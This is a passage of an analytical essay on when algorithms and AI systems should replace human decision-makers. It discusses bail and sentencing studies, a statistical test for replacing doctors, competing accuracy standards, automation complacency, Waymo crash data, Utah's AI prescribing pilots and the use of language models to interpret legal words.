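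The exception is a theory that sets a strict upper limit on sentences. If the limit for this burglary is five months, the judges exceeded it once and the program exceeded it twice. Showing that a program is more consistent is therefore only a partial answer to Ryberg, and it fails for anyone who holds such a theory.

### Weighing rival theories of punishment

Thomsen's more ambitious answer to the disagreement between theories is to build our uncertainty about them into the program. He imagines a judge who thinks consequentialism is 55% likely to be true and a rival theory 45% likely. One sentence is very slightly better than another according to consequentialism, but morally horrendous according to the rival theory. If she follows the theory she finds more likely, she runs a 45% risk of doing something terrible for almost no gain. Thomsen thinks she should instead weight each theory's verdict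 by how credible she finds the theory.

A program could do the same arithmetic. Thomsen supposes that three theories have a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being true and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is about 101 days. He warns that this simple average assumes that errors matter equally under all the theories and in proportion to their size. Under many theories they don't, because too much punishment is much worse than too little.

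The result depends heavily on that assumption. The average of 101 days is the best choice only if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size. If every day of error is equally bad, the best sentence is 135 days, because up to that point each added day brings the sentence closer to theories with a combined credibility of 55% and further from a theory with 45%. If a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few, the best sentence falls to 30 days. The theories and their credibility are the same in all three calculations, so the choice of how to weigh errors can by itself more than quadruple the sentence. Ryberg complains that penal theorists have barely discussed how to make that choice.

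The legal scholar Courtney Cox is more sceptical about what can be programmed. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) agrees with Thomsen that a judge should sometimes act against the theory she prefers. But Cox only sketches how to decide when to do so, and argues that uncertainty about which theory is right is considerably harder to deal with than uncertainty about facts.

Supporters of automated decisions often argue that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, named after the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary superhuman judge, Cox (2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument and replies that we are often unsure what "better" means. Cox says most automation requires "fixing in advance much of what, rationally, should be left open".

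Thomsen could answer that his program accounts for the uncertainty by giving weights to several theories. But the weights are fixed too. A judge who hears a powerful argument about deterrence can give deterrence more weight the next day, while the program will keep using 30% until somebody changes it. That is partly an advantage, since two people who commit the same crime in the same week should probably get the same sentence. Officials could also meet some of Cox's concern by reviewing the weights every year and publishing their reasons. But they couldn't let an unusual case change their minds about the theory while they were still deciding that case.

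Language models fit Cox's description less well, because a user can ask one to weigh several theories of punishment again in each case. Nobody would then know exactly how much weight each theory got. Even if the model left open how to weigh them, whoever tested it would need an answer key, which fixes what counts as a better decision. Cox warns that people who overlook this uncertainty may misjudge a machine's performance. The same difficulty arises with contracts and statutes, where lawyers disagree about what makes a reading correct.

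### Past decisions as the answer key

Developers often avoid these questions by using past human decisions as the correct answers, which is convenient because courts and employers have thousands on file. But the economist Mullainathan describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

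A program that learns from such a record tends to average out the variation between judges. It won't remove a mistake that most judges share, such as punishing too harshly, which is why Thomsen prefers hand-written rules for sentencing.

Ryberg argues that having punished earlier offenders too much is no reason to continue, even if continuing would mean treating offenders the same this year as last. But he also sees a dilemma in choosing what to train a sentencing program on. A program trained on real sentences would be workable but might not improve anything, while one trained on the sentences experts think offenders should have received might be so lenient that no government would use it.

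Testing has the same problem as training. Suppose a program agrees with recruiters about 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, either the program or the recruiter was wrong, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* compares language models with professionals who used the same structured guide to judge offenders' risk. The models put 47% of their assessments in the range from medium-high to high, compared with 30% for the professionals, and gave much more weight to the offender's history. The models may have overestimated the risk, or the professionals may have underestimated it. Finding out would require tracking what the offenders went on to do.

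### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

American bail decisions seem ideal for such a test. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and within months the court knows whether a released defendant missed his hearing or was arrested again. The law also gives the judge a narrow aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges must release most defendants while keeping such misconduct low, and may not consider anything else, such as whether a defendant admits guilt. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Chiao would compare computers with existing practice rather than with an ideal no court has reached. This comparison is fairly straightforward for bail, unlike sentencing, because the law defines what counts as an improvement.

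Even so, researchers can see how defendants behaved only if judges released them. Suppose an algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. His record looks harmless, and most released defendants with similar records behaved well. But the judge may have jailed him because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, which wasn't in the algorithm's data. If researchers assume he would have behaved like those released defendants, they give the algorithm too much credit.

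The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* suggests that the missing outcomes may also make judges harsher than they should be, because only lenient decisions can turn out visibly wrong.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues looked for evidence that did not depend on guessing what jailed defendants would have done. They trained an algorithm to predict risk and checked what happened to the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again. These rates are striking because the judges had presumably jailed the members of the group who looked most dangerous.

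Kleinberg and colleagues also compared strict judges with lenient ones. If strict judges were good at predicting risk, the extra people they jailed would be the next most dangerous. But the strict judges seemed to pick these people from every level of predicted risk. If they had followed the predictions, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing fewer than half as many people, or reduced it by 75.8% more while jailing the same number.

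Angelova and colleagues deal with the missing outcomes by using the largely random assignment of defendants to judges. Suppose that, among defendants with a low risk score, one judge releases 70%, another 80% and a third 90%. Because chance largely determined who got which judge, the three groups of defendants should be much alike. If 10%, 11% and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested, extending the trend gives an estimate of about 13% for an algorithm that released all the low-risk defendants, including those whom real judges jailed.

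They then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled merely because she releases more people, some of whom will get into trouble. When the rates are equal, any remaining difference reflects how well she chooses whom to release.

The judges in this study, in a large mid-Atlantic city, saw the algorithm's recommendation and could override it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

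Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, however. Thomsen points out that if police arrest members of a minority more readily, arrest records will exaggerate how often members of that minority reoffend, and an algorithm trained on those records will too. The algorithm can still score well on a test that uses the same records. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only failures to appear in court, which depend less on whom the police choose to stop. Biased policing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

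### Average judges and the best judges

When the remaining 10% of judges overrode the algorithm, their decisions were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's. A court that automated all its bail decisions would lose these improvements.

Conversable Economist, an economics blog, summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of this research as showing that the top 10% of judges outperform algorithms. This slightly overstates the finding, because these judges already had the algorithm's recommendation and the study measured how well they departed from it. The study doesn't show that they would beat the algorithm without its help.

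The better judges seem to have succeeded by using information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant news. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants.

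Whether to compare an algorithm with average judges or the best ones depends on the alternative to using it. A defendant who doesn't know which judge he will get should compare the algorithm with the average judge, and Conversable Economist favours the algorithm for a loved one in that position. A city doesn't have enough judges in the top tenth to hear every case, but it could let those judges override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it.

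This matters most when the average difference is small. The blog also reports Sunstein's figure that, in the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%. With a five-point gap, quite a few individual clinicians could be better than the formula.

Averaging people's results can also make them look less skilled than any of them is. Suppose two doctors are exactly as skilled as a program, so both lie on its ROC curve, but they disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. The cautious one flags 90% of the patients who will fall ill and 50% of those who won't, while the relaxed one flags 50% and 10%. Their averages are 70% and 30%. At a false positive rate of 30%, the program might catch 78% of the patients who will fall ill, so it seems to beat the doctors, although neither is less skilled than it is.

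The best human decision-makers are hard to identify. The better judges in the bail study had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience to the rest, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would have to select judges on their past results, and with a limited number of cases, some will look excellent or terrible by luck.

### Replacing some people and not others

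Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical tests for replacing human decision makers with algorithms*, propose a test that takes luck into account. They used data from a free health service in China for couples planning a pregnancy. Doctors had judged which pregnancies would be risky, and the records showed which ended in an abnormal birth. The researchers trained a program on about 150,000 cases, drew its ROC curve and compared each doctor separately with the curve.

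Some of the doctors diagnosed almost every patient as high-risk and others hardly anyone. The median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses in the data. If 40 of those pregnancies ended badly and the doctor had warned of 20, her measured true positive rate would be 50%, but with so few bad outcomes her real rate could easily be anywhere between about 35% and 65%.

The simpler version of the test therefore gives each doctor the benefit of the doubt. It works roughly as follows:

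1. Calculate the doctor's true and false positive rates, and draw a region around them that very probably contains her real rates.
2. Take the highest true positive rate and the lowest false positive rate anywhere in that region, and imagine a doctor who achieves both.
3. If even this imaginary doctor falls below the program's curve, replace the real one. Some cut-off then lets the program beat her on both rates, even on the most generous reading of her record.
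4. Otherwise, keep her.

A doctor may stay either because she is as good as the program or because there are too few cases to tell. Feng and colleagues describe this version as conservative, since it replaces people only when the evidence is overwhelming. They prefer a Bayesian version, which replaces more doctors. It starts from an assumption about how likely different error rates are and updates it with the doctor's record. How strong the evidence should be and how large a margin to require are partly moral questions.

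Under the Bayesian test, the program outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. On a separate set of cases, replacing those doctors with the program and keeping the rest raised the true positive rate by 46.6% and cut the false positive rate by 10.1%. The program would replace 51.2% of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. The program improved results because many of the doctors were worse, though it was not especially good itself. It scored a little over 0.68 on a common measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

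Combining people and software in this way seems more sensible than using only one of them for everybody. But the test assumes that each doctor considers a missed problem equally bad for every patient. A doctor might warn more readily when a woman has already lost two pregnancies, because another loss would be especially painful for her. The test may count this as poor prediction, although the doctor is making a humane judgement about how bad a missed problem would be. A warning might also lead a couple to get treatment that prevents the problem, and the doctor's good advice would then count as a false positive.

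A program can also beat a doctor overall without beating her on every patient. Knowing which cases to leave to her would be better than replacing her on all of them, but when Feng and colleagues tried a method that chose between doctor and program for each case, it did no better on these data than replacing doctors entirely.

The test also needs many similar decisions with measurable outcomes. A bail judge may hear thousands of cases, but a judge who sentences two murderers a year will sentence too few in her career for anyone to estimate her error rates, even if people agreed on what counts as an error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when people rarely make a certain kind of decision, the group may be detectably worse than a program even though no one can tell which members to replace.

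## Whether a system must be better and safer than the human it replaces

Feng and colleagues would replace a doctor only when her record showed that a program would very probably have done better. A health service could require less, accepting a slightly worse program that saves a lot of money, or require more, keeping its doctors until a program makes only a fraction of their mistakes. So people who agree about how accurate a system is can still disagree about whether it is good enough to take over.

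### Four possible bars

Suppose an agency's officials decide 10,000 claims a year and get 500 wrong. For simplicity, assume every error does the same harm.

The lowest standard requires only that a system be good enough and cheaper. The agency could accept a system that makes 550 errors if the savings do more good than the extra 50 errors do harm. This is the standard in ordinary benefit-cost analysis, which treats accuracy as one benefit among several.

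A second possible bar is equality, which allows the system up to 500 errors. Officials in Utah, which lets AI systems handle some prescriptions, seem to have had a similar bar in mind. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists among its encouraging early results that clinicians agree with one system's recommendations as often as they agree with each other.

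The outperformance requirement is stricter because the system must make fewer than 500 errors and also be safer. A system can be better without being safer if it makes fewer errors in a normal year but carries a small risk of a disastrous one. Woods, who would use machines wherever they do better than people, comes close to endorsing this requirement.

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues propose the strictest requirement in a 2019 article. They think software should generally not take over high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Under this requirement, the agency might have to turn down a system that makes 450 errors and wait for one that makes 100.

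### Two imperfect procedures

Three of these bars compare a system with human performance, a comparison that critics of automation sometimes regard as a trick. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai defend it in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*. They argue that government already runs on algorithms, meaning the mental habits and office procedures officials use to decide cases. Officials get tired, forget things and discriminate, so Coglianese and Lai, like Chiao, would hold them to the same standards as software.

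Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should consider machine learning only if it can state its goal precisely, has data on many similar cases, and can retrain the system as the world changes. The agency should then check whether the system meets the goal better than people do, and how it affects the people it decides about and the wider public. Coglianese and Lai prefer working through such a checklist to calculating a single net benefit. A more accurate system might still fail on their approach, for instance if it confused claimants so badly that many gave up.

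Solove and Matsumi are much more sceptical in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. The "Awful Human Argument" is their name for the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly, and they point out that bad human decisions don't make machine decisions good. That is true, but it isn't an objection to anyone who compares how well humans and machines decide.

Their better objection is that people and software may not be doing the same job. Software tends to favour whatever is easy to count. In their college admissions example, the most consistent method might be to look only at grades and test scores, but a college also wants some students with unusual experiences and a balanced class. A program that predicts grades better than the admissions staff do outperforms them at only one part of their job.

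Language models have since weakened Solove and Matsumi's claim that machines cannot make such trade-offs. But the college still has to decide what makes one class better than another before anyone can judge whether the model chooses well.

The two positions overlap more than their tone suggests. One of Solove and Matsumi's main concerns is deciding the length of a prison sentence, which would probably fail Coglianese and Lai's requirement of a precise goal. Driving has a much clearer goal, and Solove and Matsumi mostly leave driverless cars out of their criticism.

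### The case for a low bar

A slow decision can do as much harm as a wrong one. If the officials take six months over each claim and a system takes a day, a claimant might reasonably prefer the system even if it makes 550 errors. Some people currently get no decision at all. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports estimates from Nolla Health, a company that sells an AI app for treating acne. About 100,000 people in Utah have active acne, but only about 10% ever see a dermatologist. The average wait is 61 days, and 11 counties have no dermatologist. Price matters too. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the app costs about $5 a month, plus the cost of any medicine, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

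Suppose that of 1,000 people with acne, 100 see a dermatologist, who chooses the right treatment 95% of the time. An app that is right only 90% of the time but reaches 500 people would give 450 of them the right treatment, compared with 95 now. It would also give 50 people the wrong one. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but 50 wrong prescriptions for a drug that can damage the liver could easily outweigh the benefit.

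One reply is that people who never see a dermatologist may still get help from a family doctor or buy a cream at a pharmacy, so the alternative to the app is often better than nothing. The argument also justifies the app only for people who would otherwise go without. If an insurer later stops paying for dermatologists because the app exists, the app has replaced them, and the insurer has to compare the two.

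Another reply is that when an agency accepts 50 more errors to save money, it keeps the savings while claimants suffer the errors. The agency could spend some of the savings on a quick appeals process. If appeals corrected a quarter of the 550 errors, about 410 would remain, fewer than the officials made. But that depends on the claimants harmed by errors appealing, and those who most need a benefit may be the least able to do so.

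### Supervisors who stop checking

Zerilli and colleagues base their high standard on how people supervise a good system. Someone usually stays on to watch the system and step in when it fails. But when a system is right nearly all the time, the person watching comes to trust it and stops looking for mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues cite decades of research on automation, in aviation and elsewhere, which suggests that experts do this as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it.

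A poor system avoids the problem because its frequent mistakes keep people alert, and an almost perfect one hardly needs a supervisor. The danger comes from systems in between, which are reliable enough that supervisors become less alert but still make mistakes they need to catch, as these invented figures for the agency show.

| System | Errors it makes | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that remain |
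|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 800 | 60% | 320 |
| Good | 400 | 10% | 360 |
| Excellent | 100 | None | 100 |

The good system makes half as many errors as the mediocre one, yet more errors reach claimants.

However, all three arrangements leave fewer errors than the 500 that officials make on their own. The good system makes only 400 even if its supervisor catches nothing. Inattentive supervision therefore gives the agency a reason to leave the supervisor out of its calculations, but it doesn't obviously mean that a system must beat people by a wide margin. Complacency also isn't a concern if nobody was ever going to supervise the system.

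Zerilli and colleagues could answer that the supervisor is mainly there in case the system fails in some new way. Such failures are too rare to have much effect on a measured average, so a wide margin works as insurance against them. They also suggest dividing the task. At a border, software might check passports if it does so almost perfectly, while customs officers handle everything that needs judgement. The officers would then do their own work instead of monitoring the software.

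### One faulty update

A simple calculation shows how much a rare failure can matter. Suppose the agency's system makes 400 errors in a normal year, 100 fewer than the officials, but a faulty update would make it err in half of all cases that year, which is 5,000 errors. If *p* is the chance of such an update in any one year, then

expected errors = (1 − *p*) × 400 + *p* × 5,000

If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected total is 392 + 100 = 492, slightly better than the officials' total. If it is 1 in 40, the expected total is 390 + 125 = 515, which is worse. The system and the officials do equally well if the chance is 1 in 46.

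Nobody can estimate the chance of a faulty update that precisely. If the chance is 1 in 50 a year, the system has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and if it is 1 in 40, about 78%. So the agency would learn almost nothing from even a perfect ten-year record about whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

The officials are much less likely to fail together. Suppose 50 of them each decide 200 claims and get 10 wrong, making 500 errors in total. If one official starts getting half of hers wrong, the total rises to 590. A ministry can mislead all of them at once with a mistaken instruction, but some may notice and object.

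If the agency finds the fault after a month and restores the old version, the fault adds about 380 errors instead of 4,600. Even if the chance of a fault is 1 in 40, the expected total for the year is then about 410. Checking 20 random decisions a week would probably be enough to find the fault that quickly, because about ten of them would be wrong instead of the usual one. This check would help claimants more than reducing the system's errors in a normal year to 350.

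The expected total also counts 5,000 errors in one year as equivalent to 100 errors a year for 50 years. The 5,000 in one year may be worse, since an appeal tribunal that can handle a few hundred cases could not cope with thousands. But an agency that discovers a single fault can reopen every claim it affected, while most of the officials' scattered mistakes will never be found. Discovering the fault later is of some help if the agency owes people money, but very little if a hospital has given them the wrong drug.

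### Repetition, tricks, lost skills and blame

A system can also repeat an error across every case even without a faulty update. Solove and Matsumi argue that human inconsistency limits the harm of bias. That protection disappears if every employer uses the same system, the situation that worried the German workshop participant. The reply is that testing and correcting one program is easier than retraining a thousand recruiters. This answers the worry only if somebody does the testing, which gives regulators a reason to demand more of a system as more institutions rely on it.

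Manipulation is different because it can make a system worse after it has passed its tests. Suppose 200 ineligible claimants learn a form of words that gets them approved. The agency's errors rise from 400 to nearly 600, although the software hasn't changed. Doctors raised a similar worry about Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah: people with substance use disorders could trick such a system into supplying drugs, a concern reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team found possible weaknesses when it tested the system. The office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and the system is not allowed to renew controlled drugs.

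A trick that fools software can spread online in an afternoon, whereas a patient who fools one doctor has to start again with the next. But the company can block the trick everywhere once it learns of it.

Officials who no longer decide claims also gradually lose the skill. Zerilli and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that an experienced operator who only monitors a process may become an inexperienced one. If an update made the system faulty, the agency might have nobody left who could take over. One remedy is to give a random 5% of claims to officials. At the error rates above, this would cause only about five extra errors a year, and it would give the agency a current record of human performance to compare the system with.

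Finally, there may be nobody to blame. Utah has tried to prevent this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription in these trials is issued under a named doctor's licence, that companies must self-insure or buy malpractice cover, and that patients can still sue. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be. Insurance can compensate a patient without settling that question, but it doesn't help someone who wants a person to answer for the mistake. A doctor who never saw the prescription is poorly placed to do that.

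### What the driverless-car figures show

Driving provides unusually good evidence on replacing people because crashes are easier to count than unjust sentences, although driving is not a decision about a person in the way that sentencing or awarding benefits is. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

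Raw crash counts for Waymo and human drivers aren't directly comparable, because Waymo has to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't call the police. Waymo bases the human figure on police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It then raises the figure for injury crashes, because a federal estimate suggests that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have roughly 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

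In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took a different approach to the reporting problem. They read descriptions of driverless-car crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

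ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* is a smaller study of older software. It used incidents from 2021 to 2024, including 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was too small to be reliable. The researchers also relied on Waymo for its mileage, and other companies did not provide theirs.

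Both comparisons use an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver would want to compare those two. Waymo says no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types, and that it is hard to estimate how many miles unimpaired people drive. For a city deciding whether to allow the service, the average driver is a more reasonable standard, provided the taxis replace a broad mix of ordinary trips.

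The crash figures also come from city streets, while the recent problems occurred on freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after several entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Still, a fault in shared software can affect every car that meets the same situation, so it can endanger more people than one human driver who misreads a closed lane.

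A company can send a correction to every car, which it can't do with human drivers, but the correction has to work. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations came after the company said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

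The crash record still counts despite these faults. On city streets, the cars probably now meet even the standard set by Zerilli and colleagues, who said that no autonomous vehicle met it in 2019. But the record of earlier software versions is only indirect evidence about the next update. To show that its cars are "safe enough", Waymo itself relies on a safety case rather than the comparison. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a version of the software poses no unreasonable risk, and Waymo prepares it before releasing that version.

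### Testing a prescriber in stages

Utah is testing AI prescribers on real patients while gradually reducing supervision. In October 2026 it began letting Nolla Health's app prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The app analyses images of the patient's face, asks about medical history and chooses from eight creams and other topical medicines. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample of at least 10%. KDXU says these checks will be weekly, while HealthDay says monthly.

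The app must meet two conditions before each reduction in supervision, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Its prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss a single "hard stop", a case where it should have passed the patient to a doctor because the drug was unsuitable.

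A perfect score on hard stops is less demanding than it sounds if few patients need stopping. If only five of the first 100 do, a system that catches just 55% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. This helps, especially if many of those cases were dangerous, though the company ran the tests itself.

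The required rate of agreement varies between trials. Legion Health's AI, which renews existing prescriptions and must call in a clinician if it detects mania or suicidal thoughts, has to exceed 98% on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That fits the state's policy of requiring more evidence where mistakes would do more harm. However, the rates aren't directly comparable, because renewing a prescription is close to a yes-or-no decision, while two good dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same patient.

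Utah has also had to revise its tests. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have been mostly for a few common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 within each group of medications. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the office to suspend the trial, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. About three months into the trial, the office knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

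Starting with safety is sensible, but a system that is only safe meets none of the four bars, because even the lowest requires some benefit, such as lower costs or patients who no longer run out of their medicine. Agreement with doctors can't show that a system outperforms them, just as agreement with judges couldn't for a sentencing program. To find out whether Nolla's app is better, Utah would need to compare the skin of the app's patients after a few months with that of similar patients who saw a dermatologist. Nolla already asks its patients to check in every week, so the data on them should be easy to collect.

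## Testing language models on the meaning of legal words

Courts often have to decide what a word in a contract or statute means. American judges usually give a lot of weight to its ordinary meaning, or how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. The outperformance requirement is therefore easier to apply to interpretation than to sentencing, because researchers can compare a system's answers with those of ordinary speakers. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions, a remark quoted in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025).

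Judges occasionally use surveys, but they mostly rely on their own sense of the language, helped by dictionaries and imaginary examples. Generative interpretation, in which judges ask a language model what a word means, gives them another source. So far this has been decision support, but a judge who always adopted the model's reading would have automated that part of the case.

### A trampoline and a robbery

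*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes two cases from 2024 in which Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried generative interpretation. In one, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a man faced a claim that he had installed an in-ground trampoline negligently. His insurance covered liability arising from landscaping, so one question was whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. The court decided the case without answering that question. In a separate opinion, Newsom explained that "on a lark" he had told a clerk to ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. Newsom thought this matched how people use the word.

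In *United States v. Deleon*, a man pointed a gun at a shop cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines lengthen a robber's sentence if he "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, applied through bodily contact or with some device. He had already reached the same definition using dictionaries. Merely pointing a gun at someone would not seem to meet this definition, but the court held that the longer sentence applied.

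Newsom favours consulting models mainly because they learn from a huge range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, whereas a dictionary gives the judgement of a few editors. He also thinks models could make judges more open about their methods. A judge can look through several dictionaries for a definition that suits him, and he seldom explains his choice. With a model, he could publish all his questions and its answers. Models are also much cheaper than surveys. If both sides can ask the same model before going to court, they may be able to predict the result and settle.

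### What the model calculates

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. After "have a nice", one small OpenAI model gives "day" 47.7% and "weekend" 9.8%. A chatbot picks the next word partly at random, favouring more probable words, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, and each word it picks affects the words that follow.

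The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose article *Generative Interpretation* (2024) gave the method its name, sometimes looked at these probabilities directly. One of their examples is a real prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and asked which filing determined the length of the marriage. At the relevant point in its answer, the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

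The figure of about 95% is the model's probability that "second" comes next in a sentence it has already begun in a particular way. It does not measure the share of English speakers who would choose the second date. In another example, Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 how likely policyholders were to expect their insurance to cover a burglary, and it wrote "90%". This is a different kind of number, because it is part of the text that the model produced.

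Arbel and Hoffman want judges to use models as one tool among others, not to be replaced by them. They say the techniques still need refinement and validation but are good enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods.

### Rerunning the examples

Grimmelmann and colleagues tested Arbel and Hoffman's examples because they considered them the most careful work of this kind. If these examples proved unstable, a judge typing a question into a chatbot would have even less reason to trust the answer. For the prenuptial agreement, they changed details irrelevant to the agreement's meaning.

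| Model | How the question or answer ran | Which filing the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 (2022) | "The … filing" | Second, by more than 100 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | "The … filing" | First, by about 2 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | "The date of the … filing" | Second, by about 5 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Multiple choice | Whichever was option A |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Multiple choice | Second, in either order |

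In the first two rows, changing the model reverses the answer. In the third, GPT-3.5 contradicts itself because its sentence starts differently. The fourth is the worst result, since the model picked option A 91% of the time regardless of its content.

The last row is more encouraging for generative interpretation. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, gave the same answer when the options changed places. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also seemed less sensitive to the order, but they often avoided choosing, and the couple's names affected their answers. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when Jennie filed for divorce and Mark had to pay, and 49% of the time when they swapped roles.

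A chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions about landscaping to GPT-3.5, it answered that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. They traced the difference in answers to the words that happened to appear in its definition. If the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the odds of a yes to the trampoline question fell by about 30%. If it listed two man-made features, such as fences and paths, the odds rose by about 40%.

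Asking the same question many times, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, deals with part of this problem. If a court asked a model 1,000 times and 640 of the answers were yes, another 1,000 attempts would probably give a similar figure. But that figure would describe one model's response to one wording, and would not show that 64% of people agree.

Some choices that affect a result are hard for a judge to see. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether "flood" in an insurance policy included floods caused by people. Arbel and Hoffman studied this question using the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. These lists work rather like map coordinates, with related words close together. Using ten models, they measured how close the policy clause was to natural causes of flooding, to man-made causes, and to a few unrelated terms that served as a check. The natural and man-made causes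 were mixed together, which they took as support for the view that a flood can be man-made.

To make such a comparison, a researcher must choose a point to measure from and a way to put different models on a common scale. Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the same models, terms and data but tried a reasonable alternative for each choice. A simpler scale weakened the result. Measuring from a different point made the unrelated terms fail their check. When they changed both, the results separated natural causes from man-made ones, which reversed the conclusion. They object that Arbel and Hoffman made the original choices in their code without mentioning them in the article, so a judge relying on the article could not have known that the choices mattered. Grimmelmann and colleagues don't call the choices themselves unreasonable.

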